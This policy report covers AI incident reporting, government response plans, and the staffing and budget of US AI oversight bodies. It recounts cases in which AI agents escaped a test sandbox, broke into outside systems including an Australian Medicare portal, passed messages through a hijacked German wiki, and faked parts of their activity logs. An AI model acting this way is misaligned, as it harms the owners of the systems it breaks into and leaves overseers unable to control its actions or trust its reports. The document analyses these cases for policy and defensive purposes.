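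OpenAI says the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

European Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their respective incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also said it had communicated with law enforcement, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives no date.

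California did not require a report. A state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident must involve one of the following:

- death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
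- a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception

Nobody was hurt, so only the last category could have applied. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception. KQED interprets that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could therefore argue that the law applied, but would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

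OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

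The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. They began checking the reported weakness on Monday 14 September and confirmed it on the 15th. The government took nine days from the email to tell the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator about the breach. By then, 92 days had passed since the breach. OpenAI had taken up to 54 of those days to find it and at least 29 more to report it.

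Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the portal held aggregated statistics, not patients' medical histories. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the intrusion. He said the agent might have affected three other health-related sites.

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, though the government plans to introduce one in 2027. A task force is considering whether anyone broke the country's existing laws against computer intrusion. These offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply when an AI agent does something its developer did not ask for.

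### Three deadlines for the same incident

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery. The EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines for reporting incidents. Developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The longest deadline is 15 days. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious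 Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

The table shows when reports would have been due if all three sets of rules had been in force and had covered both incidents. The EU deadlines are based on its five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

| Event that starts the clock | New York | EU code | California | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff notice agents online in late May (taken as 26 May) | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June | Continued testing |
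| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August | Announced it on 21 July |
| OpenAI records the Medicare breach, by 12 August | 15 August | 17 August | 27 August | Emailed the agency on 10 September |

Once OpenAI understood the July attack, it acted faster than any of the deadlines required. A report in May would have been far more useful, and even California's 15-day deadline would have fallen a month before the attack. The definition of an incident therefore matters more than whether the deadline is three days or 15. New York defines incidents almost exactly as California does, so its shorter deadline would probably not have produced a report on either breach.

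Requiring a report within 72 hours of every unauthorised connection could overwhelm a small office. A better rule would require a fast report whenever a model enters an outside system, and a monthly summary of escapes that stay inside the company. The deadline should run from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, as in New York, so that it could not postpone its report while it checked the facts. The law should also require the developer to warn the victim directly, because all three sets of rules require reports to public authorities.

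The EU's rules also depend on developers recognising what they must report. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI knew about this for weeks before it became public, without disclosing it. The company said there was no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI met the duty to report without undue delay.

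### Finding out what went wrong

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the July attack with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. Their findings are therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether managers should have stopped them in May.

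Rep. Casar's office asks in its *Oversight letter to OpenAI* when the company could have halted the attack, but members of Congress have had little success obtaining key records. California's attorney general has also announced an investigation. An investigator with legal powers should be able to see the agents' activity logs and written reasoning, the tools they could use, and the messages in which employees raised or dismissed concerns.

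### The planned US-China incident channel

A planned channel between the US and China would let Washington quickly tell Beijing that an escaped model was not an American attack. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls and that China did not immediately say whether it accepted. The next day, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on an "incident line" and would discuss its procedures in Shenzhen about two months later, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

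Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the public still did not know how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, who would staff the alert line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments also have to decide whether a company's escaped model counts as such an incident if it has done no damage yet.

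Governments can learn from the history of nuclear hotlines. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev. The next year, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. It carried written messages, which gave translators an exact text, and operators tested it every hour. In 1971 the two countries agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to open centres, staffed day and night, that also exchange routine notices such as warnings of missile tests.

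A direct line between governments doesn't help if one side refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel should therefore connect duty officers who can receive and acknowledge a message without political approval. The first alert could list only the affected systems, what the sender has shut down, how the recipient can block further access and when the next message will come. Governments would also be more willing to send an alert that did not have to explain how the model escaped.

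### The first 72 hours

RAND Europe's 2025 study of loss-of-control emergencies recommends that developers and governments agree on what counts as such an emergency, set clear rules for escalating warnings, and practise following them. OpenAI's experience in May supports the advice on escalation, because the staff who saw the warning signs and the leaders who could have acted on them understood the situation differently. OpenAI has since clarified who must respond and who can stop or restart a run. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

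Suppose a developer is 90 days into the $20 billion training run. At 3 a.m. on a Saturday, a monitor reports that the unfinished model has connected to a foreign hospital's computer during a practice task. Nobody knows whether the model has changed anything there.

| Time after the alert | What has to happen | Authority needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 minutes | On-call staff check the alert and pause the run if they cannot rule out an escape | They can stop the run without asking an executive |
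| 30 minutes to 2 hours | Security staff cut outside connections, save the logs and lock away the weights | They can shut down systems that other teams use |
| 2 to 6 hours | The company phones the hospital and the cybersecurity agencies of both countries | A duty manager can disclose unconfirmed facts |
| 6 to 24 hours | Officials judge the danger and alert other governments | A named official can share company secrets abroad |
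| 24 to 48 hours | Cloud companies and other developers search for related activity | They can exchange technical details and suspend accounts |
| 48 to 72 hours | The company files its formal reports, and officials decide whether to warn the public | One agency has the final say on the warning |

The company should give engineers written authority to pause the run without waiting for a manager. The run uses about $6.8 million of computing an hour, so an engineer who fears being blamed for a false alarm may otherwise delay. Ten false alarms, each leading to a two-hour pause, would waste about $137 million, or 0.7% of the run's cost, and the company should accept that loss in advance.

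Stopping the run may not end the emergency, because the model could have left programs on other companies' machines. In July, agents gained access to a third company's cloud platform before they reached Hugging Face. Investigators also need to check early whether the model's weights have been copied to outside machines. Copying such large files takes hours even on a fast connection, so records of outgoing data should show it. Investigators could concentrate their search for a stolen copy on servers powerful enough to run the model.

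By Saturday afternoon, the developer may say it has contained the model. Officials should treat this claim as unconfirmed until someone outside the company has seen the logs. They should first warn hospitals with similar systems privately, because a public warning could help criminals find the same weakness. But if patients are in danger, officials should warn the public without waiting for a repair.

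The legal deadline might not help in this case. California and New York both require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but an intrusion that has not hurt anyone may not count as a critical safety incident. Legislators could fix this by making the danger alone enough to require a report.

Government offices need to rehearse too. In the Medicare case, 72 hours after OpenAI's email would have been early on Sunday 13 September, before Services Australia had begun to validate the report. An exercise should therefore take place on a weekend, use the real phone numbers and simulate an official not answering.

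After 72 hours the pause would have cost about $490 million, and the developer would want to restart. The person who decides whether to restart should not be responsible for the run's schedule. Before agreeing, they should know how the model got out, see that engineers have closed that route, and replay the incident to check that the monitors now catch it. This could take weeks. On 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the July attack, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. If the $20 billion run stopped for that long and its chips stood idle, the delay would cost about $6 billion. The developer should therefore plan in advance how to use the chips for something else, such as serving customers with older models, so that it does not restart too soon to save money.

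## Staff, money and legal powers a government needs

No American agency has the staff and legal powers to do all the work that large training runs create for a government. Several agencies test models for hacking ability, but no agency has authority over pacing. CAISI, the main civilian testing office, has been running on about $15 million a year. Money is the easiest shortage to fix. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes giving CAISI $84 million a year, about the cost of 12 hours of the $20 billion run. Hiring specialists takes longer. Companies or a president could also misuse an office with real power over frontier AI.

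### What each task requires

In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Most proposals for reforming it predate the change and use the old name.

| Task | Skills and computing | Clearances | Legal powers and political access | US bodies now, and the gap |
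|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding large runs | Chip, power and satellite analysts; auditors who can read job records | For foreign runs | Compulsory confidential reports; a right to inspect | Intelligence agencies and the export-control bureau look abroad; no federal body can demand regular reports at home |
| Testing models | AI engineers, hackers, biologists; chips on an isolated network | For weapons-related tests | Access before release; a direct line to whoever can block it | CAISI, the NSA, Treasury, CISA and Energy's laboratories overlap; access is voluntary |
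| Setting the pace | Auditors, forecasters, competition lawyers | For some staff | A law that sets the limits | None |
| Protecting sites and weights | Security engineers, counterintelligence officers | High | Minimum standards; staff vetting | The NSA, FBI and CISA offer help, mostly voluntary |
| Avoiding war | Intelligence analysts, military planners, diplomats | Highest | Existing presidential powers; access to the president | Intelligence agencies, Pentagon and State Department; much of the technical evidence is inside companies |
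| Negotiating limits | Verification engineers, arms-control diplomats; a trial data centre | High | Authority to trade export controls for inspections | Treasury has led the public talks, State has the arms-control staff and Commerce has the controls |
| Handling emergencies | On-call responders, forensic engineers | For some staff | Power to demand logs and order a shutdown | CISA, the FBI and the NSA can help; none is clearly in charge |

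Expertise and legal powers often belong to different agencies. Under the June executive order, the NSA, Treasury and CISA develop the classified hacking tests and only have to consult CAISI's parent agency, NIST, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. But CAISI holds the testing agreements with the developers, and its mandate includes biological risks. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories have classified sites and experts on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but the order gives the department no role.

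The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, also has no role in the order, but it took the year's most drastic step when it restricted access to Anthropic's two models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and cabinet members were fighting over. A Senate bill would give the bureau $414.2 million for 2027, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is nearly 28 times CAISI's budget, though the bureau also controls exports of many other goods.

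CISA helps to protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services. By June it had lost about a third of its staff and was on its third acting director. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that the White House wanted to cut another $700 million from CISA's budget, more than eight times the sum IFP proposes for CAISI. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos to selected partners, CISA still had no access to it. Treasury, which runs the clearinghouse for software repairs, knows the banking system well, but the Brennan Center doubts it has the expertise to lead a government-wide response.

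In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate these agencies. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* lists its four leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too. The force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), so its recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027. It can settle disputes between agencies, but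 only Congress can give them new powers over companies.

The Institute for Progress would make Commerce the lead department and CAISI the central source of expertise. The NSA would help companies with security, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would manage biological risks, and Treasury would be responsible for the banks. This division is sensible because each agency would work in the field it knows and all would share one set of test results. The plan would still need somebody with legal authority over pacing and one official in charge of emergencies that span several fields.

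### What CAISI's budget buys

CAISI's $15 million for fiscal 2026 includes $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a government technology fund, which was half of a two-year loan. The loan ended with that fiscal year, so the budget falls back to about $10 million unless Congress provides more. According to IFP, CAISI could run basic tests and write basic standards with a budget of $26 million, and with $84 million it could carry out all of its tasks on preparing for advanced AI in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

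The larger figure follows from a few assumptions. IFP starts with a federal salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover other employment and operating costs, which gives about $351,000 per person. It adds 10% for further overheads, then 10% of the result for outside contracts and 8% for computing. With the 184 staff that IFP recommends, the sum is

184 × $351,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $84 million

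Each employee therefore costs about $456,000 in total. At that rate, the main proposals would support these numbers of staff:

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's funding for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, with the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill H.R. 9363 | 44 |
| $27 million | White House request for 2027 | 59 |
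| $84 million | IFP | 184 |
| $100 million | Estimate by Representative Jay Obernolte, the House bill's sponsor | 219 |

The House bill would authorise spending, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP points out that NIST's leaders could also move money from their own $1.1 billion research account, about 70% of which is flexible. The 2026 funding deal may limit that flexibility, because it requires agencies to get congressional approval before shifting funds to create programmes or cutting more than 5% of a programme's money or staff, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

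The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. That fits the institute's own 2025 figures of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. IFP calculates that the US government would have to give CAISI $850 million to spend the same share of its total budget as Britain does. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but these include lawyers, economists and policy officials.

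The British institute's influence comes only partly from its money. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, and in 2025 a former AI chief of Britain's signals intelligence agency became the institute's interim director. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none that CAISI found. This is only suggestive, because developers choose what to publish and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

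### Staff needed to test every release within 30 days

If five frontier developers each release six models a year and each model spends 30 days in testing, an average of about 2.5 models will be in testing at once (30 models × 30 days ÷ 365). Releases will not be evenly spaced, though. If they came at random, three teams would be enough on 76% of days and five on 96%, so an agency with a legal deadline would need five. Companies may also time their releases to answer a competitor's, which would make the peaks higher.

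Suppose each team has 16 people: four for hacking, three for biological weapons, four for loss of control, three for automated AI research, and two to run the computers and write the report. If testers spend a quarter of their time on leave, training and other duties, five teams require 107 people. Another 30 could build new tests to replace those that models have learned to recognise. With one support worker for every eight specialists, a ratio within IFP's range, the total is

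(5 × 16 ÷ 0.75 + 30) × 1.125 ≈ 154

These people would cost about $70 million a year. With a budget of $84 million, CAISI would have only 30 people left for writing standards, studying foreign models and everything else. IFP allots $13.7 million to monitoring AI progress and running tests, enough for about 39 people, so it seems to expect much lighter testing.

The team sizes are guesses, and the number of staff needed depends heavily on the workload. Each row below is based on having enough teams to cover the workload on at least 95% of days.

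| Case | Teams | Staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 5 | 154 | $70 million |
| Only 12 major releases a year get the full test | 3 | 106 | $48 million |
| AI agents do half of the testers' work | 5 | 94 | $43 million |
| Developers release twice as many models | 9 | 250 | $114 million |

The $26 million version of CAISI could support about one such team, which could test 12 models a year if they arrived one after another. The most practical rule would be to run full tests on major releases and quick checks on minor updates, with a full test whenever a quick check gave a worrying result. Computing is a smaller expense, and the 8% IFP allots to it would rent about 250 H100 chips all year at $2.60 an hour each. Long tests of AI agents could need many more chips, which developers could supply as long as the testers controlled what ran on them.

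Filling the jobs may be harder than paying for them. At five net hires a month, CAISI would take two and a half years to grow from 33 staff to 184. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House hearing that these experts could easily earn more in industry, and suggested recruiting them for short tours of duty. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a reserve of private experts the government could call in during a crisis. A presidential memorandum in June ordered something similar for national security.

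Unstable leadership can make recruitment harder. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Since then, the head of NIST has also been running CAISI.

### Four possible designs

A small expert hub tests models and advises officials but cannot give orders. At its best, it works quickly, companies trust it with secrets because it cannot punish them, and many agencies use its results. The British institute comes close to this ideal. The main weakness is that officials and companies can ignore a hub, as the administration largely ignored CAISI in June. A hub also needs developers' consent to test their models, so it could lose access to the most worrying ones.

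Developers would find it much harder to ignore a regulator that could block a release. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, is a step towards such a regulator. It would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license the organisations that audit developers, but companies would not have to follow the auditors' advice. In the best case, a regulator gives developers clear rules, firm deadlines and a right of appeal. It fails if Congress grants strong powers but too few staff, because an overworked office will approve everything or delay everything. Its rules may also become outdated. Winter and Bullock mention a 1992 law on home audio recording that personal computers made largely obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

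In a security-led system, the NSA or a similar agency would run classified tests and keep the results secret. It could use its knowledge of foreign hackers, protect companies' secrets and act within hours. The main danger is that it would make a bad decision that nobody outside could detect or correct. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center warns in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy would also make it harder to share results with allies or hire AI researchers who are foreign citizens.

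The most drastic option is a national project, in which the government runs the training itself. A congressional commission on China called for one in 2024. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests how to make such a project safer but takes no position on whether it would be wise. Under its proposals, Congress would give a board of technical experts binding power over decisions to train new models or give existing ones more freedom. One team would estimate the risks and another would manage them. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Anyone who disagreed with a safety decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case.

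A well-run national project would end the race between American companies, put the most valuable model weights behind one set of defences and make a pause easy to order. However, the government would be trying to win while also deciding whether it was safe to continue. A rival could see the project as the bid for dominance that MAIM predicts states will sabotage. A single $20 billion run would also cost about four fifths of the $24.9 billion that the Senate bill provides for NASA in 2027.

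A combination of the first three designs would probably work best. CAISI could do most of the testing, with a legal right of access, and the NSA and the Department of Energy's laboratories could handle the classified parts. A separate official could hold a narrow power to block a release, subject to court review. The case for a national project is weak unless companies prove unable to protect or control their models. Officials should still plan for one, because a frightened government might otherwise improvise it.

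### Build capacity now, or restrict before it is too late?

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They call this "radical optionality". They assume that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that nobody knows what form the risks will take, that AI will need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. They conclude that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is worth its cost to taxpayers. They would require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, fund CAISI and staff it with more experts than its present work requires.

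Winter and Bullock argue for waiting because early rules can quickly go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek released R1, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let a regulator update such definitions without a new law.

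In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI researcher Barnett warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Barnett lists 15 ways this could happen and judges how easily a government could reverse each one.

| How reversible | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less computing; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can survive without people |
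| Difficult | Untracked chips; more widespread chip production; training spread over small clusters; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Cheating on chip monitoring; companies' political influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Barnett mainly argues that training is much easier to control than use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch far more machines, and no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Officials may also get no clear warning before they pass the point of no return.

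Both proposals call for compulsory reports, whistleblower protection and close tracking of capabilities, and neither calls for an immediate halt. But Winter and Bullock want measures that barely burden companies, while Barnett would accept small drawbacks now to keep a later halt possible. He would discourage direct chip sales to small buyers, who could rent computing instead. He also suggests permanent inspectors at AI companies, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants.

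Barnett's warning is most persuasive where a danger spreads quickly. Open-weight developers catch up in about three to seven months, far less than the two and a half years CAISI might need to reach 184 staff. An agency that starts hiring or a legislature that starts drafting only when the danger appears will be too late. The warning is less useful for deciding which model to stop, because nobody can yet say exactly what makes a model catastrophically dangerous. Governments should therefore hire now and pass the cheap measures that they could not introduce quickly, such as chip registration and compulsory reports. Stricter limits could follow under an if-then rule.

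### Capture, political abuse and concentrated power

An agency is captured when it comes to serve the companies it oversees. The Brennan Center cites reports that the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, helped persuade Trump to hold back the executive order on testing. Sacks dropped his opposition after officials shortened the review period. Some developers had also made large donations to Trump or projects linked to him. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that Kupor, one of the Super Intelligence Force's leaders, was a managing partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A past job does not prove bias, and governments need people who know the industry, but officials should sell relevant investments and stay out of decisions about former employers.

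Some plans to strengthen CAISI would also bring it closer to AI companies. The Institute for Progress supports a foundation through which industry and charities could pay for some of CAISI's activities, and wants CAISI to subsidise AI companies' safety research. Donations should go into a common fund that donors cannot direct, and the people who award subsidies should not test the recipients' models.

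A president can misuse the same office. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge found that the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Transformer links Burns's removal from CAISI partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. The Associated Press reports that CAISI's officials were more recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear the White House will alter or bury its findings.

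Winter and Bullock would rely on Congress and the White House to oversee regulators. That would help against an overzealous agency, but much less against a president who abuses power. Their advice not to expand emergency powers is more useful here, because an agency that is good at testing models threatens citizens much less than one that can take over companies. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

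The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority. Fixed terms for its leaders would help keep it independent, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. Duties written into law may last longer, so Congress could require the authority to publish its reasons, send full test results to selected members of Congress and defend its decisions in court. CAISI still publishes some of its methods, including a draft guide to evaluating how much AI improves people's ability to do a task, on which NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. But unless outsiders can see the test results, they cannot tell whether officials acted on them.

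Even an honest office would hold too much power if it collected every developer's plans, tested the models and decided which could go on sale. Testers should therefore file dated findings that the official who makes the decision cannot change, and an inspector general should be able to read them. Separating testing from approval would slow decisions somewhat. In an emergency, the official could block a model at once, but the order should expire after perhaps 14 days unless a court extended it.

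### What smaller states and data-centre hosts need

Most governments do not need to test every frontier model themselves. A team of 12 specialists, costing about $5.5 million a year at rates from the Institute for Progress (IFP), could read a larger institute's results, work out what they mean for local banks and hospitals, and run a few tests of its own. IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification and on guidelines for automated research. Smaller states could also divide the testing, each specialising in one danger, long before a proposed international agency could do it for them. These states would need a written promise that they will receive the results, since the US government keeps the terms of its testing framework secret.

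Every government also needs a named contact at each large developer and an emergency address that someone monitors day and night. These cost very little and might have saved Australia several days in the Medicare case.

A country that hosts a large data centre has more influence over it than the country's size suggests, because the owner cannot move the building. It should still set its conditions before construction starts, since investors will regard later demands as a breach of the deal. A permit could require the owner to name whoever controls the chips, report large training runs, disclose incidents and admit inspectors. The host needs engineers who can read records of the computing jobs and a regulator who can order a shutdown without destabilising the grid. It also needs an agreement with the developer's home country about whose orders take precedence. Otherwise a foreign export order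 could cut off the host's banks and hospitals from a model running inside its own borders.

If governments followed Barnett's advice to keep chips in a few large sites, the countries hosting those sites would gain business from countries that have no clusters and need to rent computing. The renting countries would then depend on another government's permission to use AI. In return for not building their own clusters, they could reasonably ask for guaranteed access and for warning before anyone cuts it off.
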